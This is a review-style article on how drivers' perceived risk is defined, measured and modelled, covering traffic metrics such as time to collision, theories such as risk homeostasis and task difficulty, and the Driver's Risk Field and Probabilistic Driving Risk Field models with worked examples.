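# Models of drivers' perceived risk and their use in automated vehicles

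## Perceived risk and the quantities that describe a traffic encounter

In road traffic research, perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels to a person in a vehicle. It can rise and fall within seconds as other vehicles merge, brake or pull away. A model of perceived risk is a formula or trained computer program that uses measurable quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars, to predict how much risk a person would report. In manual driving, such a model helps explain when and how hard drivers brake or steer. In automated driving, software can use the model to predict when the people on board will feel unsafe and choose a path and speed that alarm them less.

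### Feeling at risk and being at risk

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity. Xiaolin He (2024), in *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour*, contrasts this actual risk with perceived risk, which also depends on the person, how the vehicle has performed and the surroundings. The two often rise and fall together, since a car that cuts in close and then brakes is both dangerous and alarming. But perceived risk can also be higher or lower than actual risk.

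Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, point out that people can mistake completely safe behaviour for a threat if it is unusual and the vehicle gives little sign of what it will do next. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Some took over before the car had made its manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. One driver recalled a colleague in the car saying after such a takeover, "it would have turned, but it looked scary". Some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, but the interviews cannot confirm this because nobody can know what the car would have done.

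The opposite case is harder to detect, because a driver who feels no danger has nothing to report. The nearest evidence comes from the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. That vehicle then left the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not brake. Of 76 drivers who had received reminders to supervise or explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object. The experimenters concluded that these drivers had seen the object without understanding that they had to act. The crashes are indirect evidence of what the drivers felt, because some of the 21 may have been alarmed and still have expected the car to stop.

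### The driver who supervises

How a person can respond to a feeling of risk depends on how much of the driving the car does. This is usually classified on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, published by the engineering society SAE International (2021). At Level 0, the car gives at most warnings and momentary help. Level 1 adds continuous support with either steering or speed, and Level 2 supports both at once, but in SAE's words the driver "must constantly supervise these support features" and steer or brake whenever safety requires it. At Level 3, the system drives under limited conditions and the person must take over on request. A Level 4 system also drives under limited conditions, but without such requests, and a Level 5 system can drive everywhere. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the occupants as only passengers from Level 4 upwards.

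A Level 2 driver therefore resembles a passenger, in that they don't produce the car's movements and may not know what it will do next, but they are responsible for the outcome and have a brake pedal. An alarmed passenger may complain, and Nordhoff heard from drivers who switched the system off because their passengers were uncomfortable. An alarmed driver may take over control. A driver who feels no alarm may fail to correct the system's mistakes, which is the driver's job at this level.

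Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured how reactions differ between driving and supervising. In a simulator, 48 drivers met pedestrians and oncoming cars, sometimes while driving themselves and sometimes while supervising the automation with their hands off the wheel. They knew that the automation could not detect hazards. When supervising, they looked at the hazards about as early as in manual driving, and earlier in one of the six events, but they acted later. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, manual drivers reacted on average 0.58 seconds before the event became an actual hazard, and supervising drivers 0.39 seconds after. For the other two hazards that developed fully, supervising drivers reacted about 0.6 and 1.1 seconds later than manual drivers. Part of the delay may be the time drivers need to put their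 hands back on the wheel. Even so, the result fits the test-track crashes, since supervising drivers took longer to act on a hazard they had seen.

After long uneventful use, drivers can supervise the automation even less closely. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), drivers said they had become complacent with Autopilot, and some reported mind wandering or sleeping at the wheel.

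Too much perceived risk leads drivers to distrust an automated system and eventually refuse to use it, and an unused system prevents no accidents, however low its actual risk. One of Nordhoff's drivers was on a motorway in perfect weather when the car braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour for no visible reason. The driver did not use the system for the next month or so. Good safety figures may not win such people back. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people wanted automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers and did not accept cars that were only as safe.

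### Describing an encounter in numbers

Most models start from the same few quantities, which describe a subject vehicle, whose driver or passenger judges the risk, and a neighbouring vehicle that may collide with it. For example, a subject vehicle travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) approaches a car travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) in the same lane. Both cars are 1.8 m wide, and the gap between them is 30 m.

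Those 30 m, from bumper to bumper, are the gap, $g$. The relative velocity is the difference between the two vehicles' velocities, and when the gap is shrinking it goes by the name of closing speed:

$$\Delta v = v_s - v_n = 27.8 - 19.4 = 8.3 \text{ m/s (from unrounded speeds)}$$

Here $v_s$ is the speed of the subject vehicle and $v_n$ that of the neighbouring vehicle. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until the two touch if both carry on as they are:

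$$TTC = \frac{g}{\Delta v} = \frac{30}{8.3} = 3.6 \text{ s}$$

Hayward introduced time to collision (TTC) in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls it the most used measure of its kind. Because a short TTC means danger, many researchers prefer its inverse, $1/TTC$, which increases with danger.

Time headway divides the same gap by the subject vehicle's own speed. It is the time the subject vehicle needs to reach the spot where the car ahead is now:

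$$THW = \frac{g}{v_s} = \frac{30}{27.8} = 1.1 \text{ s}$$

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reports that authorities in several countries base their advice on following distance and their thresholds for fines on headway.

Required deceleration is the gentlest constant braking that would just avoid contact, bringing the subject vehicle down to 70 km/h at the moment the gap runs out:

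$$a_{req} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2g} = \frac{8.3^2}{2 \cdot 30} \approx 1.2 \text{ m/s}^2$$

That is mild. The hardest braking in He's simulator experiment was 8 m/s². But the formula supposes that braking starts at once.

Looming, finally, describes the encounter as the driver's eye receives it: the image of an approaching object grows while it keeps the same direction in the field of view. (A car in the next lane also grows as it comes nearer, but its image slides off to the side.) If $W$ is the width of the car ahead, and the distance from the eye to the front bumper is left out for simplicity, its image fills an angle $\theta$ of roughly $W/g$. In the example this is 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees. The angle grows at the rate

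$$\dot\theta \approx \frac{W \, \Delta v}{g^2} = \frac{1.8 \cdot 8.3}{30^2} \approx 0.017 \text{ rad/s}$$

or about one degree per second. Dividing this rate by the angle itself makes the width cancel:

$$\frac{\dot\theta}{\theta} \approx \frac{\Delta v}{g} = \frac{1}{TTC}$$

The image of the car ahead is growing by 28% per second, and 1 divided by 0.28 gives the time to collision of 3.6 seconds. So a driver could in principle estimate the time to collision from the image alone, without knowing the distance, speed or size of the other car.

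If neither driver nor automation does anything, the numbers change at very different rates:

| Quantity | At the start | After 1 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 30 m | 21.7 m | 13.3 m |
| Time to collision | 3.6 s | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Time headway | 1.1 s | 0.8 s | 0.5 s |
| Required deceleration | 1.2 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |
| Growth of the image | 1.0°/s | 1.8°/s | 4.8°/s |

Over the same two seconds, time to collision falls at a constant rate, the required deceleration more than doubles, and the growth rate of the image increases fivefold. Researchers have to determine empirically which of these curves a driver's perceived risk follows, and models based on different quantities will predict different curves.

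Each measure also fails in some situations. If both cars drive at 100 km/h only 10 m apart, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, the required deceleration is zero and there is no looming. Only the headway, at 0.36 seconds, shows how little time would remain if the car ahead braked. Westhofen and colleagues describe a similar failure at intersections, where time to collision is often infinite because a simple prediction seldom puts two vehicles at exactly the same point at the same moment. Traffic researchers developed many of these measures to find near-accidents in their observations, not to describe how anyone felt. According to He, the measures' relation to perceived risk is still not well established.

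### Six factors that may shape the feeling

The gap enters practically every account of perceived risk. Six further factors are more open to dispute.

- Relative velocity sets how fast the gap closes, and so governs both time to collision and required deceleration.
- Acceleration changes the closing speed from one moment to the next. If the car ahead in the example brakes at 2 m/s², the time to collision drops from 3.6 to 2.7 seconds and the required deceleration rises from 1.2 to 3.2 m/s².
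- The subject vehicle's own speed could matter even at the same relative velocity, because everything on the road arrives sooner and a mistake costs more.
- Crash consequence, or severity, is how bad a collision would be if it happened: at equal gap and closing speed, a driver may fear a stationary lorry more than a garbage bag.
- Motion uncertainty is what the driver cannot know about how the vehicles will move next, such as whether the car ahead is about to brake or how exactly the subject vehicle will hold its lane.
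- Curved lanes upset any calculation that extends present velocities in straight lines. On a bend with a radius of 250 m, a car 30 m ahead in the same lane sits about 1.8 m to the side of the subject vehicle's straight-ahead line, a full car width, so such a calculation lets the two cars miss each other.

These factors are hard to separate. Raising only the subject vehicle's speed also raises the closing speed and the energy of a crash. Raising both vehicles' speeds by 30 km/h, to 130 and 100 km/h, gives a cleaner comparison. The gap, closing speed, time to collision, required deceleration and looming are unchanged, but the headway shortens from 1.1 to 0.8 seconds. If people then report more risk, the subject vehicle's speed has its own effect, though the comparison does not show whether they fear the shorter headway or the more severe crash.

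A model can also contain a factor that nobody has isolated in this way. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) explicitly assumes that drivers feel more risk at higher speed because a collision would be worse. The assumption is plausible, but a good overall fit to ratings would not confirm it, since the model's other terms might account for the fit.

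### Measuring the feeling

The simplest way to measure perceived risk is to ask drivers about it. In He's simulator, the experimenter asked the driver after each event to rate numerically how dangerous it had been. Such ratings are easy to collect and understand, but they reduce a whole episode to one number. People looking back on an experience give great weight to its worst moment and little to how long it lasted. As He, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, a brief fright and a long period of moderate unease can therefore receive the same score.

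Continuous devices record perceived risk as it develops. Researchers have given participants sliders and hand-held controls. In a study by He, drivers squeezed a pressure sensor on the steering wheel harder the less safe they felt, while a bar of ten lights showed them their current rating. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), however, cites a simulator comparison of comfort ratings in which separate entries on a smartphone were more repeatable and less biased than continuous pressing.

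Takeovers can be recorded without questioning drivers, which leaves little room for misreporting, but they are a coarse measure of perceived risk. Only 7 of He's 25 participants braked in any of the 20 events, so this measure would have detected nothing for most drivers. On the road, people also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. Nordhoff's drivers did so because they were in a hurry, enjoyed driving or felt embarrassed by how the car drove.

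Physiological signals could provide a measure of perceived risk that does not depend on what people choose to report, but the results so far are mixed. In He's experiment, drivers' pupils widened as perceived risk rose, mainly in the most critical events. Heart rate rose during events but did not track how critical they were, and the skin sensor gave usable readings for only two people. He and colleagues later compared pupil and heart signals from nine simulated events with curves of perceived risk reconstructed from ratings. The pupil response led the curve by about 0.4 seconds and the heart response lagged it by about 2.5 seconds, but the height of neither peak reliably matched the peak in perceived risk. Physiological signals can therefore help to time a rise in perceived risk, but its size still has to be estimated mostly from ratings.

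## Theories of what drivers monitor

A rating records how much risk a driver feels, but not what the driver monitored to judge it. Since the 1930s, psychologists have proposed that drivers monitor the free space ahead, the likelihood of an accident, learned safety margins or the difficulty of driving. The theory a modeller chooses determines which quantities belong in the formula and how they combine.

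### The field of safe travel

Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, described driving as staying inside a field of safe travel, "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded". Obstacles limit this field, and so does the car's speed, since a fast car cannot turn sharply. Gibson and Crooks held that the field exists whether or not the driver is aware of it, as *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026), a paper on parking, notes. They thought skill consisted of perceiving the field accurately.

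Within the field lies the minimum stopping zone, the stretch of road the car needs to come to a halt. Driving begins to feel dangerous when this zone is nearly as large as the field. The theory's one number is the ratio between the two:

$$\text{field-zone ratio} = \frac{d_{field}}{d_{stop}}, \qquad d_{stop} = \frac{v_s^2}{2b}$$

Here $b$ is the car's maximum deceleration, and the formula for $d_{stop}$ leaves out reaction time. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle 100 m away needs 48 m to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², so the ratio is about 2.1. Brakes that can manage 10 m/s² reduce the stopping distance to 39 m. But Gibson and Crooks expected the driver to adjust quickly to the shorter distance and return to the old ratio, in this example by speeding up to 112 km/h. They concluded that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer.

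Gibson and Crooks's ratio contains only distances, so it is the same whether the obstacle is a lorry or a garbage bag. They also argued from drawings and discussion, without measurements. Johnson, Engström and Victor note in *The Field of Safe Motion*, published by the automated-driving company Waymo, that Gibson and Crooks's idea has remained conceptual for almost 90 years. They propose to make it computable by checking whether a driver still has an escape route.

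### A level to hold or a limit to respect

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist in Canada, proposed that drivers monitor accident risk rather than free space. In his risk homeostasis theory of 1982, people accept a certain level of risk in return for what driving gives them, such as mobility and saved time. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this target level to the setting of a thermostat. In the theory, drivers become more careful when they perceive more risk than the target and less careful when they perceive less. The resulting accidents affect how much risk the survivors perceive. If the theory is right, safer cars and roads cannot lower the accident rate per hour of driving for long unless the level of risk people accept also falls.

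The Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala developed a rival account in the 1970s, which Summala refined in 1988. For them, perceived risk is the subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence:

$$R = P \times C$$

If perceived risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, a driver who thinks hitting a lorry would be ten times as bad as hitting a garbage bag should feel equally at risk when the bag is ten times as likely to be hit. Zero-risk theory, however, holds that people feel no risk in ordinary driving. *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* describes driving under this theory as a mostly automatic routine of keeping safety margins, such as a time headway or a distance from the lane edge. In this account, drivers feel no risk as long as events match their expectations,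 and they correct only when perceived risk crosses a threshold.

In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, Summala and Näätänen argue that experience shifts the threshold at which drivers become afraid, so that they keep margins that are too short and make objectively dangerous manoeuvres out of habit, without feeling afraid.

A pair of simple formulas brings out the difference between the two theories. If $u$ is the strength of the driver's correction, $R^*$ the target level, $R_T$ the threshold and $k$ a positive constant, then

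$$u_{target} = k\,(R - R^*), \qquad u_{threshold} = k\,\max(0,\; R - R_T)$$

A driver with a target level of risk corrects constantly, because perceived risk is almost never exactly at the target, whereas a driver with a threshold lets the car drift until risk reaches the limit. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) consider this difference decisive against homeostasis. They argue that a driver who held risk at one level would always follow a reference line, such as the centre of the lane, but real drivers wander within their lane and accept any position that is good enough.

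This argument works against a strict target but not against every version of the theory. A thermostat with an insensitive thermometer has a target temperature but still lets the temperature drift, and Wilde's claim concerns accident risk averaged over time. A better test would be a situation where risk is below the supposed target, such as an empty road. A driver there who has nothing to gain from speed should speed up if drivers try to restore a target level of risk, but has no reason to do so if they only react when risk exceeds a threshold.

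Wilde's theory and Näätänen and Summala's are hard to tell apart when drivers have something to gain. In New South Wales, cars went about 3.2 km/h faster for every 30 cm of extra lane width. These drivers would be returning to their target level of risk under Wilde's theory, while under Näätänen and Summala's they would be in a hurry and using the extra room until they reached their threshold. Kolekar and colleagues simulated a driver who only keeps risk below a threshold while trying to reach a desired speed, and this driver also went faster in wider lanes.

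### Does compensation cancel the benefit?

Much of the evidence for homeostasis has the same ambiguity. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that German taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than taxis without them and were driven more carelessly. Finnish researchers compared 548 km of road with new reflector posts and 586 km without, and found that the posts raised speeds in the dark and did not reduce accidents per kilometre. People who did not normally wear a seat belt drove faster and followed more closely when an experimenter made them wear one.

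These results show that drivers adapt to safety measures, but homeostasis requires the adaptation to cancel the entire benefit. Later research on many kinds of safety measure has generally found that adaptation offsets less than half of the benefit. In the United States, road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, and vehicle safety standards account for most of the decline. A law in Newfoundland raised seat belt use from 16% to 77%. Observers found similar changes in drivers' speeds, following distances and behaviour at junctions there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time. The exception was that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways, whereas compensation would have made them faster.

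A defender of homeostasis can reply that the target level of risk must have fallen. But if the only evidence for the new target is the new accident rate, the theory can accommodate any result. Wilde did look for independent influences on the target. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, he reports that fatal accident rates per head in seven countries rise and fall with the economy, which he attributes to changes in the risk people accept in return for driving. But the economy also affects who drives, when and how far, so this correlation is weak evidence about drivers' targets.

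Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, defends the theory differently, suggesting that compensation may fail only where drivers cannot cancel the change in risk through their behaviour. In a simulator where they could, drivers overcompensated on specific behaviours. This supports the idea that drivers respond to a change in risk, but homeostasis should return risk to its target level, not permanently overshoot it. The defence also lets the theory's supporters dismiss many unfavourable results unless they specify beforehand where compensation is possible.

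More recent studies also find compensation, but not universally. *Evaluation of assistance systems allowing older drivers to intercept moving inter-vehicular space* reports that drivers with a display to help them cross between moving cars left slightly smaller safety margins in some conditions, especially older drivers. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found an association between safety systems and speeding tickets in national data from Israel. When the researchers accounted for parking tickets as a sign of a general tendency to break traffic rules, the association held only where there were parking tickets.

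National accident rates cannot show what individual drivers monitor from one second to the next, because drivers might compare their feelings with a target even if the accident rate falls. A more serious problem for computing perceived risk is that the theory does not specify how drivers estimate risk or how strongly they respond to a difference from the target.

### Whether drivers can judge the odds

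A driver who compares accident risk with a target needs some idea of how likely an accident is. McKenna (1982) and Rundmo and Nordfjærn (2017) doubt that people can estimate such probabilities. One reason is that drivers have few accidents to learn from. They average about one crash every 12 years, according to Science Serving Society, the website of the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans. For someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, that is one crash in 12,000 trips. A change in driving style that doubled the danger could easily go unnoticed for years, and every uneventful trip would seem to confirm that the new style was safe.

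The psychologist Ray Fuller had evidence that drivers do not regulate their speed by estimating the risk of an accident. According to Fuller, people prefer to drive more slowly than the speed at which their estimate of this risk begins to rise above zero. If they were aiming for a target level of accident risk above zero, they would drive faster. At the speeds they prefer, their feelings of risk are unrelated to their estimate, so a driver can feel some risk while believing there is no chance of an accident.

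Theories differ in what they mean by probability. If drivers don't know the odds of a crash, that weakens Wilde's theory the most, because its target is a level of accident risk. Summala's later work relies mainly on learned safety margins, and a driver can keep two seconds behind the car ahead without knowing those odds. Critics have objected that drivers would have to learn an implausible number of margins for different situations. The reply is that roads are predictable and forgiving, and people have years of experience in moving around before they drive.

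Kolekar and colleagues still multiply probability by consequence, but they define probability more narrowly, as the driver's belief about where the car may be in the next few seconds, given imperfect perception and steering. Drivers get feedback on this whenever they steer, so they could learn it without having accidents. The concept is still not precisely defined. *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) describes the same factor in Näätänen and Summala's theory as the importance a driver gives to a hazardous event. Importance need not follow the rules of probability, and it could already include some of the consequence.

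### Difficulty as the source of the feeling

Fuller's task-capability model, first published in 2000, compares the demands of the driving task with the driver's capability at that moment, and does not use accident probabilities. Demand depends on the road, the weather, other road users and the car's own speed and path. Capability depends on the driver's physical abilities, training and experience, and falls with fatigue, distraction or alcohol. The task becomes difficult as demand approaches capability. If demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control and has a collision, unless they are lucky and, for instance, someone else gets out of the way.

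Fuller first proposed that drivers keep this difficulty within a preferred range, mainly by changing speed. At first he expected drivers to feel risk only near the limit of the range. He changed his mind after an experiment with road videos in which ratings of felt risk rose steadily with speed, closely following ratings of difficulty, while estimates of crash risk stayed low until a certain speed. In his 2008 theory of risk allostasis (stability achieved through change), drivers feel risk continuously and learn from that feeling how difficult the task is. Summala suspected that the participants in the experiment had confused felt risk with difficulty.

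Because the theory includes the driver's capability, the same gap and closing speed should feel riskier to a tired driver than to a rested one, even if both think an accident is impossible. The theory also explains why people slow down when a second task takes up their attention. *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* notes that drivers lower their speed or pause a conversation when the driving becomes demanding. A theory based on probability can also explain this, but only if drivers think an accident is more likely when they are paying less attention.

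Fuller's account shares a weakness with Wilde's. As long as nobody knows how wide a driver's preferred range is, any failure to react to a change can be explained by saying that the change was too small to take the driver outside it. Broughton and colleagues (2009) tried to derive a firm prediction. They reasoned that motorcyclists should speed less in towns than car drivers do, because motorcyclists find towns particularly difficult, since they dislike braking and other road users often fail to see them. Motorcyclists' own reports agreed with this prediction. In British speed measurements, however, motorcyclists broke urban limits about as often as car drivers and more often exceeded them by a wide margin.

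Only Fuller's difficulty theory has trouble accounting for the consequences of an error. Staying in a lane beside water is no harder than staying in an equally wide lane beside grass, but leaving the lane is far worse beside water. Kolekar and colleagues cite a study in which drivers kept further away from water. A supporter of Fuller could plausibly answer that people accept less difficulty when more is at stake, but the theory would then need a rule for how much the consequences change the driver's limit. Näätänen and Summala's formula already includes consequences.

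### From theory to computation

Some models, such as the Driver's Risk Field (DRF) and the Probabilistic Driving Risk Field (PDRF), multiply the probability of a collision by its consequence. This requires specifying where vehicles might go and assigning a value to the consequence of each possible collision. The DRF also has a threshold for action. Models based on difficulty instead calculate how much a driver would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision. The Potential Collision Avoidance Difficulty (PCAD) model takes this approach, drawing on Fuller's risk allostasis theory and on looming. It also includes the severity of a possible collision, which difficulty alone does not measure.

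## Models that multiply probability by consequence

Näätänen and Summala defined perceived risk as probability times consequence, but applying this definition to a car in moving traffic requires quantifying both. Two groups at Delft University of Technology published ways of doing so in 2020. The Driver's Risk Field (DRF) describes where the subject vehicle may end up, given that its driver perceives and steers imperfectly, and treats all other vehicles as stationary. The Probabilistic Driving Risk Field (PDRF) describes where a neighbouring vehicle may end up, and assumes that the subject vehicle continues its current motion.

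### The Driver's Risk Field

Kolekar and colleagues took the rough shape of the field from a simulator experiment in which obstacles appeared at 77 positions ahead of the car, and then wrote equations for a field that moves with the car. The calculation starts with the path the car would follow if the driver held the steering wheel still. This path is an arc with the radius

$$R_{car} = \frac{L}{\tan \delta}$$

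where $L$ is the distance between the axles and $\delta$ the angle of the front wheels. On a straight road the arc becomes a straight line. Every point on the road then has a distance $s$ along the arc and a distance $d$ to the side of it. Across the path, the field has the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian):

$$z = a(s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{-d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Its height $a$ and width $\sigma_i$ both depend on the distance ahead:

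$$a(s) = p\,(s - v_s t_{la})^2, \qquad \sigma_i = (m + k_i|\delta|)\,s + c$$

Here $v_s$ is the subject vehicle's speed, $t_{la}$ is how many seconds the driver looks ahead, and $p$ sets how steeply the height falls. The width starts at $c$ beside the car and grows with distance at the rate $m$. Steering increases that rate by an amount set by $k_1$ on the inner side of a bend and $k_2$ on the outer side. The height reaches zero at the distance $v_s t_{la}$, where the field has to stop because the parabola would rise again beyond it.

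The second ingredient is a map that assigns a cost $C$ to each small cell of the scene, depending on what occupies it. The model multiplies field by cost in every cell and adds up the products:

$$R_{DRF} = \sum_{\text{cells}} z \cdot C$$

Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, fitted the field to a driver on a test track and arrived at $p = 0.04$, $t_{la} = 3$ s, $m = 0.0055$ and $c = 0.75$ m. (They describe $c$ as a quarter of the car's width, although 0.75 m would make the car 3 m wide.) With these values, the height of the field at the car 30 m ahead in the running example is

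$$a(30) = 0.04 \cdot (30 - 27.8 \cdot 3)^2 \approx 114$$

If the subject vehicle were travelling at 50 km/h, the field's height at the same spot would be about 5. The field would end after 42 m instead of 83 m, so the car ahead would be near the field's far edge. When the field is added up over a car 1.8 m wide and 5 m long, the risk at 100 km/h is about 30 times the risk at 50 km/h.

These heights are not probabilities in the ordinary sense, because the height at the front bumper is 278 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Doubling $p$ while halving every cost would leave the result unchanged, so the result is meaningful only for comparing situations.

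A small rearrangement brings out how own speed enters. Since time headway is $s/v_s$, the height equals

$$a = p\, v_s^2\, (t_{la} - THW)^2$$

Risk therefore rises as headway shortens, and it rises with the square of speed when headway stays the same. If both cars travel 30 km/h faster with the same gap and closing speed, the field's height at the car ahead rises from 114 to 245, so the DRF predicts that people will report much more risk. This increase occurs because the field lengthens with speed, while the costs stay the same.

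### Curves and costs

The field curves in the direction the driver is steering. On a bend with a radius of 250 m, a car 30 m ahead is 1.8 m to the side of the straight-ahead line. A straight field would have only 14% of its central height there, while a field that follows the bend has its full central height. If the wheels still point straight ahead, the field lies over the verge and the sum includes the risk of leaving the road.

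The field also widens with steering, because people steer less precisely the further they turn the wheel. In the 2020 fit, the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ were zero and 1.38. For a car with 2.7 m between its axles, the bend requires a wheel angle of about 0.011 radians. At 30 m, the width is then 0.53 m on the inner side of the path and 0.98 m on the outer side. Most of the risk is on the outside of the bend, so a simulated driver that reduces its risk moves inwards and cuts the corner. The size of the effect is very uncertain. The test-track fit has gains of 0.02 and 0.05, which widen the field on this bend by less than 2 cm if the angle is again in radians.

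Only the cost map represents consequence. In the test-track study, it assigned 0 to the road, 250 to the oncoming lane, 500 to the ground beside the road and 5,000 to a parked car. The 2020 model assigned 2,500 to a car and 14 to the oncoming lane. None of these numbers measures injury or damage. The researchers assumed some of them and chose others so that the simulated car would match a human driver's steering and speed. In 2020 they matched it to one 25-year-old volunteer, and in 2021 to the average of five laps by one test driver.

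The costs of other objects are even less firmly set. The 2020 paper gives a roadside tree a cost of 8,000 as an illustration, twice that of a car in traffic. The 2021 paper suggests 2,000, less than half the cost of the parked car. Most of the DRF's values for consequence are placeholders. All the obstacles in the 2020 simulations were the same saloon car, so the simulations did not test whether a worse collision should count for more.

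### What the DRF leaves out

The cost map assigned a saloon car the same value, 2,500, whether it was parked, being overtaken or coming the other way. Kolekar and colleagues write that they ignored uncertainty about how moving obstacles would behave, and that later versions should include it. Both the field and the cost map also omit the other vehicle's velocity and acceleration.

At the first moment of the running example, the DRF therefore gives the same risk whether the car ahead is travelling at 70 km/h or stationary. The risks differ only as the gaps diverge, and one second later the gap is 21.7 m to the moving car and 2.2 m to the stationary one. Closing speed affects how quickly the risk changes, but not its value at any given moment. The simulated driver braked harder at higher approach speeds because the car ahead entered the field faster. A driver who can see the image of the stationary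 car growing can notice the difference before the second has passed.

The omission matters most for vehicles in the next lane. With the test-track values, if the near side of such a car is 2.6 m from the subject vehicle's path, the field there is about 2% of its height at the centre, whether the car is keeping its lane or already moving across. The field also extends only forwards, so a car closing in from behind adds nothing to the modelled risk.

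Even the role of the driver's own speed is less certain than the equation makes it appear. When He and colleagues fitted the DRF to ratings of merging and braking vehicles, they got the best result by holding $v_s$ at its initial 100 km/h, although the car was slowing down. Those ratings therefore don't support the model's assumption that the field shrinks as the car slows. The look-ahead time also changed, from 1.2 s for the merging events to 8.1 s for the suddenly appearing obstacles. At the speeds in the two experiments, these times give fields that end after 33 m and about 200 m. A look-ahead time that varies this much is hard to interpret as a lasting trait of drivers.

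### Fields around other road users

An older line of work puts the field around the other objects instead. Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced the driving safety field in 2015. In *PODAR*, Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022) describe its three parts: a potential field that weakens with distance, a kinetic field that depends on speed and direction, and a behaviour field for the driver's influence. Each object has a "virtual mass" that represents how bad a collision with it would be. Wang and colleagues also used real cars on straight stretches of motorway to test an index based on their field. *Composite Safety Potential Field for Highway Driving Risk Assessment* (2025) continues this approach, which has the advantage of giving a risk value for every point in space.

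Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic field approach for motorway driving risk assessment*, objected that the safety field did not use quantities known to correlate with crash statistics. Their alternative, the PDRF, is measured in joules. They designed it to model actual risk, for analysing traffic safety and warning of collisions. Three of its five developers later adapted it to predict the risk that drivers feel.

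For each neighbouring vehicle $n$, the PDRF multiplies the crash energy that the subject vehicle $s$ would absorb by the probability of a collision:

$$R_{n,s} = \tfrac{1}{2} M_s \beta^2 \Delta v^2 \cdot P(n,s), \qquad \beta = \frac{M_n}{M_s + M_n}$$

$M_s$ and $M_n$ are the masses of the two vehicles and $\Delta v$ is their relative velocity. The energy term follows from a simple picture of a crash in which the vehicles stay together after contact. The subject vehicle's speed then changes by $\beta \Delta v$, and the energy that belongs to this change is $\frac{1}{2} M_s (\beta \Delta v)^2$. For two cars of 1,500 kg in the running example, $\beta$ is 0.5 and

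$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1500 \cdot 0.25 \cdot 8.33^2 \approx 13{,}000 \text{ J} = 13 \text{ kJ}$$

If the vehicle ahead were a 15-tonne lorry, the energy would be 43 kJ at the same closing speed. Energy is a more principled measure of consequence than a value chosen by hand, because it depends only on mass and velocity. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out seat belts, crumple zones and where the vehicles strike each other.

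A more serious gap for perceived risk is that the formula counts only the energy absorbed by the subject vehicle. Hitting a 70 kg pedestrian at the same closing speed comes to about 0.1 kJ, less than a hundredth of the figure for hitting the car, although few drivers would fear it less. The PDRF's developers did exclude pedestrians and cyclists, but their stated reason was that the movements of these road users are harder to predict.

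### The probability of a collision

The PDRF estimates the probability of a collision at a single moment, $\tau$ seconds in the future. It assumes that the subject vehicle keeps its velocity and that the neighbouring vehicle holds a random acceleration until that moment. One Gaussian distribution gives the acceleration in the direction of travel, and another gives the sideways acceleration. Their means are typically zero, and the standard values for their spreads are 0.7 and 0.2 m/s², respectively. The probability of a collision is the share of these accelerations that would make the two vehicles' rectangular outlines overlap.

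In the running example, both cars are 5 m long and the subject vehicle gains 25 m on the car ahead in three seconds. The gap would still be 5 m if neither car braked. For the outlines to overlap at that moment, the car ahead has to brake at 1.1 to 3.3 m/s², which has a probability of about 5.6%. It also has to stay roughly in line, which lowers the probability to 5.4%. Multiplying this by 13 kJ gives a risk of 0.7 kJ.

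The result depends heavily on the choice of $\tau$. If both cars carry on as they are, the PDRF gives these values:

| Prediction time $\tau$ | At the start | After 1 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0 kJ | 0 kJ | 12.9 kJ |
| 3 s | 0.7 kJ | 10.4 kJ | 3.7 kJ |
| 4 s | 5.8 kJ | 3.5 kJ | 0.4 kJ |

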